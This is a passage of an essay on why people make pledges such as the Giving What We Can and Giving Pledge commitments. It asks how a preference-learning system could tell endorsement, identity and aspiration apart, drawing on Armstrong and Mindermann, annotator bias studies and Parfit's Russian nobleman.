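Whitfield also worked out what would follow if none of the people who ignored the first survey had given. About a tenth of the pledgers with no recorded gifts replied, and slightly over half of those had given, so about 5% of the whole group gave. Among people who had pledged before 2023, about 65% recorded nothing that year and 35% recorded something. The share who gave to highly effective charities is then:

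35% + (5% × 65%) ≈ 38%

Whitfield rounds this to about 40%. The next sentence of the evaluation mistakenly gives 40% as the share of pledgers who may *not* be giving. On these assumptions, that share is about 60%.

The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the people who recorded nothing:

| Assumption | Share of them who gave | Share of all pledgers who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who ignored the first survey gave | 5% | 38% |
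| The example above | 20% | 48% |
| Those who replied were typical | 58% | 73% |

Whitfield thinks the first row is close to the truth but not exact, since some people surely never saw the email. All three rows also assume that everyone with a recorded gift really made it. They count anyone who gave anything, so the share who gave a full tenth of their income can't be higher.

### What a lapse can mean

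Some lapses have ordinary explanations. Most people who answered the follow-up said they intended to give in future or had lacked the income to give in 2023. The average new pledger is about 30, an age at which many people go back to study, have children or change careers. Someone with no income has to give very little to keep a pledge of a tenth of her income, so a pledger who lost her job may have kept her pledge without recording any donations. Another may have given generously to a local hospice that Giving What We Can would not class as highly effective. She did not do what she pledged, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't value giving.

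On the endorsement reading, a pledger who has the money but gives nothing still values giving and has yielded to temptation. She should then tend to regret the lapse, start giving again in a later year and welcome an automatic monthly donation on payday. The people who said they intended to give in future fit this description. But a naive agent can sincerely intend every year for twenty years to start the next, and someone who has lost interest may claim the same intention to be polite. Whitfield also points out that people who still meant to keep their pledge were probably more likely to answer.

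The identity reading, by contrast, predicts that many people will hold an active pledge and give nothing. A pledger who mainly wants to think of herself as generous, or wants her friends to think so, has good reason to stop giving quietly and no reason to resign, since she can keep the title and save the money. For the 41% who record no gift even in the first year, recognition for the intention might also have replaced the effort, if that effect exists. However, a person who took the pledge at university and has since forgotten about it would leave the same record.

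If a pledge shows what someone aspires to value, the first years should be the hardest, because she is giving before she fully sees why giving matters. Some people will fail to acquire the value and stop giving. The others should find giving easier over time and seldom stop later. Whitfield's curve has this shape, falling steeply at first and then hardly at all.

The same curve could also describe people who never change at all. Imagine 100 pledgers, of whom 28 will record a gift every year, 40 will never record one, and 32 will begin and then drop out at a rate of 48% a year. Together they produce Whitfield's curve almost exactly. In the first year, 47% of those recording a gift are permanent givers. In the second year, the figure is 63%, and after five years it is 96%, simply because nearly everyone else has gone. (The real data show only how many people recorded a gift each year, so some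 pledgers may in fact stop and start again.)

A learner could use this pattern without knowing which explanation is right. In the imagined group, someone who has given for five years will almost certainly give again, whether she grew into the value or had it from the beginning. A pledge alone is much weaker evidence of future giving, because fewer than a third of pledgers are permanent givers.

When people who keep their pledges give more over time, the reason is also ambiguous. People who aspire to value giving should give more as they come to care more about it, but so should anyone who gives exactly a tenth of a rising salary. An increase in the share of income given, such as from 10% to 15%, would therefore be better evidence of caring more than an increase in the dollar amount, such as from $5,000 to $8,000.

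### Trying it first

Giving What We Can also offers a Trial Pledge, which lasts for a limited time. Some people take several in a row and raise the percentage each time. In the first evaluation, about 9% of trial pledgers had gone on to the lifetime pledge. Whitfield estimated that 10% of trial pledges were followed by a lifetime pledge, or 7.2% within a year of the trial ending. Because some people take several trials, the share of people who went on is somewhat higher than Whitfield's figures.

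The 2025 evaluation found that people who move from a trial to the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average 10% pledger. Largely for this reason, Giving What We Can raised its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value from about $2,000 to $5,000 in donations that it credits to its own work.

This result fits the aspiration reading well. Someone who senses some value in giving, but isn't sure what it is, can practise on a small scale and find out whether she comes to care about it. Raising the percentage step by step is like the music student promising herself chocolate for listening a little longer. If nine out of ten trials lead no further, that is roughly what one might expect from attempts to acquire a demanding value.

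The other two readings also predict better retention after a trial. If the pledger already values giving, she learns during the trial how tempted she will be to stop and what giving costs her, so she can make a lifetime promise with a more realistic idea of what it involves. Similarly, John's savings customers were more likely to sign up for another plan if they had completed one. On the identity reading, a six-month trial is less impressive than a lifetime promise, so it may put off people who mainly want to impress someone. Those who continue after the trial would be more likely to have other motives.

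Sorting alone could also produce the difference. On Whitfield's curve, the number of people recording a gift falls by about half in the five years after the first year, but by less than a quarter in the five years after the third. Suppose a trial changes nobody and only lets people who would have quit within two years quit before they make the lifetime pledge. Those who go on to make it will still look far more reliable than the average pledger.

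The organisation could test whether trials change people by offering a trial to a random half of those who ask about pledging and the lifetime pledge to the rest. It would then need to compare everyone in the two groups, including those who finished a trial but did not take the lifetime pledge. Until someone does this, a learner can treat a completed trial followed by a lifetime pledge as good evidence that a person will keep giving, but not as evidence of how she came to want to give.

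### Half a fortune, before or after death

The Giving Pledge began in 2010, when Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started asking other billionaires to sign. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, estimated how far its American signatories had got. They counted each couple or family as one signatory, and 57 signed in the first year. For the living, they calculated:

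share given = gifts so far ÷ (gifts so far + current wealth)

Laura and John Arnold were the only original signatories still alive who had given away more than half of their wealth. They had given an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62% of the total. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, including people who signed after 2010, eight had given at least half, during their lives or through their estates. Collins and colleagues say that 13 others fell short, which leaves one person unaccounted for, and some of the estates were still unsettled.

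The researchers work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that studies inequality, and openly criticize billionaire philanthropy. They call the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". The institute's *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025) presents the findings alongside a case for taxing large fortunes more heavily.

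According to Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, the Giving Pledge replied that the researchers relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The complaint about foundations seems mistaken. Most of the Arnolds' money went to their own foundation, and Collins and colleagues counted it. They also estimate that about 80% of the $206 billion given by the original signatories went to private foundations. The complaint about incomplete data is fairer, because the Giving Pledge doesn't track what its members give, and the researchers had to piece together their figures from public announcements and press reports.

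A more basic problem is that signatories may keep the pledge through their wills. A living billionaire who has given away a tenth of her fortune has not broken it, just as the concert-goer has not broken hers if she has been to only one concert by October. The figure of eight out of 22 is better evidence because it covers signatories who have died, but 22 people is a very small sample, and those who die in the first fifteen years are unlikely to be typical.

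Rising fortunes can also make signatories look less generous. Among the original signatories who were still billionaires, wealth had grown by 283% since 2010. Suppose someone signed with $1 billion and has since earned and given away another $1 billion. If she still has her original billion, she has given away half of the combined total. If it has grown by 283%, she has $3.83 billion and has given away only 21%. Her gifts are the same in both cases, so the lower percentage doesn't show that she cares less about giving, though it shows that she could have given more.

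The long deadline matters for the endorsement reading. Someone who wants to give but expects to be tempted by luxuries gets little protection from a pledge that isn't legally binding and that she can fulfill after her death. Putting the money into a foundation would protect it better, because she couldn't spend it on herself. Her signature looks more like a claim about what kind of billionaire she is. But she may also have signed to encourage others to give, as the founders intended. Someone with that motive may hold the value firmly and not need the pledge to help her give, a possibility the three readings don't cover.

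The letters that signatories publish hint at their motives. Collins and colleagues cite a study by Hans Peter Schmitz, who found that the writers mostly mention gratitude and a sense of obligation, and somewhat less often the harm that a huge inheritance could do to their children or the pleasure of giving. Those motives sound like actual values, but they are also what anyone would choose to write in a public letter.

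### Leaving, amending and never signing

More than a hundred billionaires signed the Giving Pledge in its first five years, but only a few dozen did in the last five, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. A few signatories have also changed their minds. The letter from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without public explanation. In 2025 Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison said he was "amending" his commitment, a change that Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* describes as a move towards for-profit efforts.

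In *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, Angelo (2026) quotes the investor as saying that he has "gently encouraged" signatories to "unsign" and that most of those he has spoken to at least regret signing. According to the headline, the campaign is working, but Angelo names nobody who left because of it. The evidence of regret also comes only from Thiel, and signatories may have exaggerated their doubts when talking to a well-known opponent of the pledge.

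A formal withdrawal is different evidence from a lapse. Someone who values giving but keeps putting it off has no obvious reason to withdraw, since she can fall behind without telling anyone and still hope to catch up. On the endorsement reading, a withdrawal therefore suggests that the person no longer values giving, never did, or still does but now thinks the pledge is a poor way to act on that value.

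On the identity reading, people should leave when the title stops being flattering. Thiel calls the pledge a "fake Boomer club" and warned Elon Musk that his money would end up with left-wing non-profits. If many billionaires came to share that view, several should leave at around the same time and few new ones should join. Only four people signed in 2024, but 14 signed in 2025, and two known changes of mind among more than 250 signatories are too few to suggest a mass departure.

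The aspiration reading allows for a third kind of departure, in which a person learns more about what she was trying to value and finds that her promise described it badly. Ellison's amendment could be an example, if he has concluded that companies can do more good than charities. He may equally have wanted to keep control of the money. How he uses it over the next ten years will be better evidence of his reasons than the announcement. We can infer even less about Armstrong's reasons from his missing letter.

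Warren Buffett's break with the Gates Foundation shows how easily a learner could misread a broken promise. In July 2026 he left the foundation out of his annual gifts, after disclosures about Bill Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whose crimes Gates denies knowing about. Lake (2026) had already reported the rift in June, in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*. A learner that had recorded "will support the Gates Foundation for life" would have to mark the pledge as broken.

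Buffett dropped one recipient but still gave roughly as much as the year before. *Buffett omits gift to Bill Gates' foundation* (Funk, 2026) reports that he gave about $6 billion to four foundations connected to his family. He also made his larger promise more specific and brought forward its end date. His children were to have distributed the rest of his fortune within ten years of his death, but he now wants all his remaining shares to go to charity by the end of 2034. He has given away more than $60 billion and has more than $140 billion left, so by Collins and colleagues' formula he has so far given away only about 30%.

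A billionaire can also give away most of a fortune without promising to. George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given away an estimated 76% of his wealth (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). A learner that took a missing signature as a sign of indifference would misjudge him. It would also learn almost nothing about the other non-signatories, because about 87% of American billionaires have not signed.

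## Can the three readings be told apart from what people do?

The giving records often fitted more than one reading, and more records of the same kind might not have helped. People's actions depend on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could ever separate what a person wants from how they act on it. They call the person's wants a reward function, and they call whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake, a planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if together they produce exactly that behaviour. Even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable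 planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

That planner is absurd, but plausible explanations can tie as well. In the earlier example of present bias, going to a concert was worth 1 unit to the woman when she planned her year and −2 on the night, so she bought the ticket and then stayed at home. Here are two full explanations:

- **Weak will:** A concert gives her 8 units of satisfaction afterwards and takes 6 units of effort on the night. She counts anything that comes later at half its value.
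- **Show:** She has no present bias. Having a plan to go gives her 1 unit, because she likes her friends to think of her as cultured. Actually sitting through a concert leaves her 2 units worse off.

Under both explanations, the plan scores 1 and the night scores −2, so they predict the same choices and the same probability of an occasional slip. But they have different implications for how to help her. If her will is weak, each concert leaves her 2 units better off, so a system that nagged her into going would help her. If the plan is only for show, the same nagging would leave her 2 units worse off each night.

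Suppose she then goes alone to a concert that her friends will never hear about. This seems to contradict the explanation that she is doing it for show, but someone could save that explanation by adding that she is also showing off to herself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some addition of this kind can always save it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer a simple theory to one that needs constant repair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore gave their learner a preference for simple explanations, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. This didn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the concert-goer wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Another is that she wants whatever she does at each moment, including buying the ticket in September and staying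 on the sofa in February. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour, while a realistic explanation must also specify how strong her biases are and when they apply.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse every preference in the weak-will explanation and assume that she always picks the option she rates worst, then she hates concerts and buys a season ticket by mistake. Her behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer.

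Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are more complex than the useless ones. Complexity also depends on the programming language. The result about opposites is harder to avoid, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little length.

Telling the readings apart wouldn't matter if the learner only had to predict what the woman does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could change their relative probability, but either theory works in practice. For a system that acts on the woman's behalf, the choice of reading matters because the system has to decide whether to nag her.

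### What a learner has to assume

In some settings, researchers can infer what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists do this, and note an open problem in both fields: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The project could assume that people mostly take routes that suit them. A similar assumption is much less safe for pledges, which people often make because they expect to act against their own plans.

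Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims that no observation could establish, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, that people don't usually choose what they rate worst, rules out the reading in which the woman hates concerts.

The values a learning algorithm infers from someone's choices can depend on what it assumes they believe. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person prefers the clip in which the robot heads left, because they wrongly believe that it will leave the grid and reappear on the right. If the algorithm has a correct model of the grid and assumes that the person does too, it infers that they like the left edge.

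Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards in it plus the value the person puts on the place where it ends. They prove that a learner can then recover the real goal despite the false belief. The proof assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants, and that they choose whichever clip they believe leads to the future they prefer. Present-biased people violate the second assumption, so the method can separate goals from false beliefs but not from weakness of will.

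Another reply is to collect different kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it. Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and call because the odds favor her, or she may be attracted to Bob and call because his confidence suggests he will win a large pot, which she hopes will flatter him. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Anyone who could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which motive she had.

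The nearest equivalent for the concert-goer is to ask her what she was thinking. Her answer would be useful, but she may not know her own values very well. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that people hold beliefs about their values and revise them using evidence, including how rewarding an experience feels. In its example, someone enjoys escamoles, then feels disgusted on learning that the dish is ant larvae. On reflection, they attribute the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects and conclude that it reveals little about what they value. An aspirant may similarly blame her boredom on an untrained ear. She may be right, but someone who will never care for music could give the same explanation.

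Extra evidence doesn't get around the theorem by itself, because talking is also behaviour, and any statement is consistent with any preferences under some planner. The evidence does help a learner that already assumes something about why people say what they say.

People make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often judge one another to be irrational and often agree in those judgments, which we couldn't do from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. Researchers can build some of this shared knowledge of psychology into a learner. The donut and cafe model accounted for present bias, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for human attention.

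This seems the best practical reply to the theorem. Experience with people is enough to dismiss the idea that a woman always picks what she rates worst. But psychology is more useful for ruling out absurd explanations than for choosing between plausible ones, and weak will and showing off are both plausible.

To choose between the readings, a learner needs situations where they lead to different behaviour, and watching may not be enough. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose a man really enjoys 60% of string quartets and 30% of symphonies, but remembers half of his bad evenings as good. He then remembers enjoying 80% of the quartets and 65% of the symphonies. He will choose between quartets and symphonies exactly as a man with an accurate memory who really enjoyed those percentages would, so a learner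 can't tell the two men apart by watching their choices.

Biechy and colleagues show that an intervention can reveal a bias that grows with a person's confidence, as confirmation bias does. After a long enough run of bad outcomes, an unbiased person gives up on the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail when the bias is fixed. These are theorems about idealised choosers. A system shouldn't cause people bad outcomes to study their motives, but it could make offers and see which ones they accept.

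### Observations on which the readings differ

If the learner assumes that one of the three readings is roughly right, the theorem no longer prevents it from making progress. It can look for behaviour that is more probable under one reading than under another:

| Observation | Endorsement | Identity | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of an anonymous version | Usually accepts | Declines if she wants an audience | Usually accepts |
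| Offer of a quiet release | Declines in advance, may accept on the night | Accepts if only others' opinions matter | Declines, or asks to change the pledge |
| Help she looks for | Someone to get her out of the door | Someone impressive to be seen with | Someone to teach her what to listen for |
| After a lapse | Tells a friend who will hold her to it | Hides it | Tells a teacher and asks what she is missing |
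| Effort after two years | Much the same | Depends on who is watching | Lower, if she has succeeded |

An anonymous pledge removes only the audience. Someone who accepts it probably isn't pledging to impress people, though she may still be signalling to herself. A refusal is harder to interpret, because she might hold the value but rely on embarrassment to get her to the concert hall. Anonymity would then remove her only penalty for breaking the pledge, so she might refuse it.

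A quiet release lets her drop the pledge without anyone finding out. If she wants protection from her own laziness, the timing of the offer matters a great deal. She should refuse in August, when she is still planning, but at seven o'clock on a wet Thursday the offer reaches her just when she wanted the pledge to hold. An aspirant has a different reason to hesitate, because she may have learned that she promised the wrong thing and want to exchange symphonies for quartets. Someone who is signalling to herself will probably refuse, since she would see accepting as a bad sign about who she is.

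Looking for a teacher suggests that someone is an aspirant rather than a person who only needs a push, but people who already love music also take classes, and someone who wants to impress people at dinner parties might too. The questions a student asks the teacher are more revealing. An aspirant wants to know why a passage is supposed to be good, and wouldn't be satisfied with a list of clever remarks about it.

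How she handles a lapse helps distinguish the readings. If she wants to appear cultured, she has reason to hide a missed concert, whereas if she wants to keep going to concerts, she has reason to tell anyone who can help. The learner would need to see her actively report or conceal the lapse, because a person's silence reveals little, as the giving records showed.

If she is acquiring the value, going should take less effort with practice, because the concerts themselves become more rewarding. If she has held the value all along, staying on the sofa should tempt her about as much in the second year as in the first. But habit makes almost anything easier, so a learner should also check whether she has begun to listen to music at home, where neither habit nor a ticket would explain it. This test is slow, and it can't identify someone who aspires to the value but fails to acquire it.

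### A worked update

Suppose the learner starts with equal priors and sees three things. The woman makes a public pledge, misses a concert early on, and then takes an online listening course without telling anyone. These likelihoods are illustrative:

| Observation | Endorsement | Identity | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Early lapse | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Private course | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

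The pledge is most likely on the identity reading, because she would be making it partly for an audience. An early lapse is less likely if she already values the music and has just protected herself against temptation. It is quite likely if she has already enjoyed the credit for pledging, or if she aspires to value the music and faces the dullest concerts first. A private course would have little appeal if she wants to be seen.

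With equal priors, the learner can multiply the likelihoods for each reading, then divide each product by the sum of all three. After the pledge and the lapse, the products are 0.08, 0.36 and 0.24, which add up to 0.68. The posterior is 0.12 for endorsement, 0.53 for identity and 0.35 for aspiration, so a learner who stopped here would favor identity. Adding the course changes the products to 0.04, 0.036 and 0.144, and the posterior to 0.18, 0.16 and 0.65, which makes aspiration the most probable reading.

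That looks decisive, but modest changes to the numbers weaken it considerably:

| Change | Endorsement | Identity | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Private course under identity: 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Early lapse under endorsement: 0.5, not 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Both of these | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

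All these changes are reasonable. Someone who signals to herself could well take a private course. People who hold a value may often lapse early, as many of John's savings customers probably did. Nobody knows how common aspirants are among people who make pledges.

The course is six times as probable under aspiration as under identity, so it is good evidence that she isn't performing for her friends. But it is only 1.2 times as probable under aspiration as under endorsement, so nearly all the evidence that she is still acquiring the value rather than already holding it comes from the missed concert. The learner should be cautious about that evidence, because she might have missed the concert for an unrelated reason, such as a cold.

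The calculation also assumes that exactly one reading is true, but she may both want her friends' admiration and be curious about the music. Suppose we add this combination as a fourth hypothesis with the same prior as the others. A public pledge is then as probable as it was under identity, because she wants admiration, and the course is as probable as it was under aspiration, because she is curious. The probability of an early lapse is again 0.6. With these numbers, the combination has a probability of 0.50, and the probability of aspiration alone falls from 0.65 to 0.33.

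A posterior of 0.65 for aspiration also doesn't mean that aspiration supplies 65% of her motivation. To estimate that share, the learner would have to model the strength of each motive and look at evidence of that strength, such as how many concerts she attends when none of her friends can come. The mix of motives may also change, since people sometimes start something to impress their friends and continue because they have come to like it.

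### When the judge has values too

A designer might try to avoid this guesswork by having human annotators read about the concert-goer and label what she "really" values, then training the learner on their labels. But these labels may depend on the annotators' own values.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied judgements about the "true self", the person someone is deep down. In their first study, observers were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In the second, this result depended on the observer's own moral values. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, who read short stories about people who had changed. They rated how far each person was now being true to their deepest self on a nine-point scale, giving an average of 6.8 for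 changes for the better and 5.2 for changes for the worse.

Other stories described changes in a liberal or conservative direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious. Liberals gave the liberal changes 6.1 and the conservative changes 4.9, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative changes 6.6. This political difference was much larger than in the original study. But many participants also saw the true self in changes they disliked, so the bias is a matter of degree.

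The third study in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) is especially relevant to pledges because it dealt with inner conflict. Some participants read about a man who felt distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but believed that this was wrong. Liberals tended to attribute the man's belief to his true self only when it was accepting, and conservatives only when it was disapproving, so neither group consistently treated reflective beliefs or feelings as the true self.

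Newman, De Freitas and Knobe also asked 54 students directly about values. In one version of the experiment, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn towards equality. In both, he sometimes acts on the feeling but wishes it would go away. Students rated whether Jim actually valued what he felt drawn to, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.4 for equality and 6.6 for discrimination. On most philosophical accounts of valuing, including Lewis's, the answers should have been the same, because Jim rejects the feeling in both versions.

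An annotator could label two pledges differently even if the psychology behind them is the same. Suppose one man pledges to give away a tenth of his income, another pledges to gamble a tenth of his, and both find it hard to keep their pledges. Annotators who approve of charity but not gambling will probably decide that the first man's pledge expresses his real values, but that the gambler's reluctance expresses his.

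*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes a student who longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she ought to study another. Knobe reports that when neither option seems morally better, most people see the unreflective desire as closer to the true self. If that is right, annotators would tend to say that the concert-goer's true self is the one on the sofa. They would be biased towards believing pledges to give and against believing pledges to appreciate Brahms.

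A learner that assumes people are good underneath would record the annotators' morals as the pledger's values, because people with different politics disagree about what goodness is. One could still defend the assumption as widely shared and fairly kind, since the learner has to get normative assumptions from somewhere.

The experiment with Jim also suggests a better way to use annotators. The students' ratings of what Jim felt and believed hardly differed between the two versions, but their judgements about his values and his true self did. With 54 students, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, a designer would probably get more reliable labels by asking annotators whether the concert-goer would accept an anonymous pledge than by asking what she values deep down. The designer could also check the answers later against what people like her did.

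## If the person later disowns the pledge, whose wishes count?

Suppose the learner has worked out, as well as anyone could, why the concert-goer made her pledge. When she made it in September, she asked the learner to keep reminding her about concerts whatever she said later. In March she says she is done with classical music and wants the reminders to stop. The learner now has two conflicting instructions, and understanding why she made the pledge doesn't settle which one to follow.

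### The Russian who didn't trust his older self

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

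Most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit agrees, as long as the person's judgement isn't impaired. A smoker who has made you promise never to give him cigarettes can't release you by pleading for one, because addiction distorts his judgement. The middle-aged Russian is calm and sane, so this exception doesn't apply to him. His earlier instruction to his wife to ignore later requests doesn't change this. Parfit compares him to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, which the troops should obey.

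The wife is therefore still bound by her promise only if the man asking her to break it is not, in the sense that matters, the man she made it to. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. In his view, a person's identity over time involves no deep fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, can be strong or weak, and where they are weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self. On this view, the wife made her promise to an earlier self who is gone, so nobody can release her from it, just as nobody could if she had made a promise to a friend who then died.

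Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that this reasoning also counts against the young man. If the older man is different enough that he can't release the wife from her promise, he is also different enough that the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. A father who sells his farm doesn't wrong the children who hoped to inherit it, because the farm is his to sell. But the young Russian doesn't own the estates yet, and the older man will.

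The wife has also changed over the twenty years, so her connections to the bride who promised have weakened. If they have weakened enough, the bride's promise no longer commits her, though Beck notes that her marriage vows would then have lapsed as well. If the change is only partial, she keeps some of her obligation. But her husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck says no one knows whether her obligation and his right cancel out.

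A learner that relied on Parfit's argument would have to measure how far a person has changed and decide how much change is too much. It would also misunderstand aspirants. Parfit's Russian sees his ideals as essential to him and dreads losing them, whereas an aspirant hopes her outlook will change. If the woman who yawned through string quartets comes to love them, her tastes in two years may have little in common with her old ones, which is what she wanted. If she concludes after a year of honest listening that quartets have nothing to offer her, she knows something she didn't know when she pledged. Either way, a large change is not in itself a reason to side with her earlier self.

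### Can anyone release herself from a promise?

The Russian had a wife to hold him to his word, but someone who pledges in private has only herself, which raises an old puzzle about obligations to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of a $5 debt. If you owe the money to a friend, you have to pay unless the friend lets you off, but if you owe it to yourself, you can let yourself off whenever you like, so it is hard to see how the debt binds you at all.

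In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned the puzzle into an argument:

1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up and so release you from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If we had duties to ourselves, the first two claims would imply that we could release ourselves from them, which the last claim rules out. Singer concluded that we have no such duties, and that someone who "promises herself" something is only expressing her resolve. On this view, the concert-goer who drops a private pledge wrongs nobody and needs nobody's permission.

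Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that people can release themselves, but that the duty holds until they do. A student who has enrolled in a class has to turn up until he signs the form to drop it. Thomas Hobbes had argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law is already free of it. Muñoz translates this into the logic of permission, where ◊ means "it is permissible that":

◊◊p → ◊p

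An act isn't already permissible just because you may make it permissible. You may ask your neighbour to lend you her bike, and if she agrees you may ride it to work, but it doesn't follow that you may take it without asking.

Muñoz admits that a duty you can waive so easily gives you no reason to comply. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know she would happily let you off if you phoned. The promise gives you a reason not to leave her waiting, but no reason to drive rather than phone. The concert-goer is in the same position, except that she can release herself without phoning anyone. On a wet Thursday she would have a duty to go to the concert, but that duty would give her no reason to go. Private pledges would then be possible but not very useful.

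Paul Schofield, another philosopher, gives such duties more force by leaving the power of release to the person's future self. The concert-goer owes it to herself as she will be in June, with the interests and wishes she will have then, to go to the concert now. She can't yet speak from that later point of view, so she can't release herself tonight. Unlike Parfit, Schofield assumes that she remains one person throughout. In the Russian's case, this favours the older man. Schofield holds that people owe it to themselves not to severely limit their future choices, and on that view the young socialist may have wronged the man he would become.

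This view has trouble with ordinary sacrifices. Muñoz objects that it would apparently forbid him to have his wisdom teeth out, because he can't consent now on behalf of the groggy man in the dentist's chair. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that what a person will want later can depend on what she does now, which is an especially serious problem for pledges. In Schaab's example, someone who plays video games instead of working on a paper will later regret it, but if he had worked on the paper, he would have grown tired of the work and stopped caring about the deadline. Similarly, the concert-goer may end up glad she went if she keeps going to concerts, but if she stops, she may become a climber who never thinks about them. She would have no complaint either way, so consulting her future self doesn't tell her what to do.

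Schaab argues instead that people can owe duties to their present selves, because releasing oneself from a duty is harder than it seems. Yuliya Kanygina gives one version of this idea, comparing two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug. A medical student does it out of bravado, while a leading scientist does it after weighing the danger to her health against a possible breakthrough. Kanygina holds that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. In Schaab's version, a person owes some duties to herself in a particular role, and can waive them only from the point of view of that role. A philosopher who owes it to himself *as a philosopher* to finish a paper can't waive the duty just because he wants to play a game.

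Schaab's view is the most useful of these to a learner, because it separates a lapse from a release. The concert-goer who stays at home in the rain has only lapsed, but she may release herself if she decides in the summer, rested and after some thought, that she has had enough. The version with roles goes too far, because someone who had lost all interest in music could no longer see things as a music-lover does, and so could never release herself. Kanygina's version avoids this problem by requiring only reflection. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, also objects to dividing a person into parts that owe each other things, because a person has interests beyond those of any one part. The concert-goer might reasonably give up music for the sake of her life as a whole.

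### Giving the power of release to a witness

The concert-goer can avoid the puzzle by making her promise to someone else. If she promises a friend that she will go every month, and the friend accepts, she owes it to the friend to go, even though the promise concerns only her own evenings. She can't release herself from that duty, and Singer's argument doesn't count against it.

This works only if the friend might refuse to release her. Muñoz mentions two ways to make release harder, both from the philosopher Daniel Kading. The friend can promise in return not to release her, or can give a third party the power to do so. The Russian got his wife to promise not to consent. The concert-goer might only need to choose a friend who thinks she gives up too easily.

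People can therefore have a good reason to pledge in front of others even if they don't care what anyone thinks of them, because a witness can enforce the pledge. In the Stanford workshop experiment, more students put money at stake when the organiser could see it. Some may have wanted to look diligent, but others may have wanted someone to hold them to their pledge.

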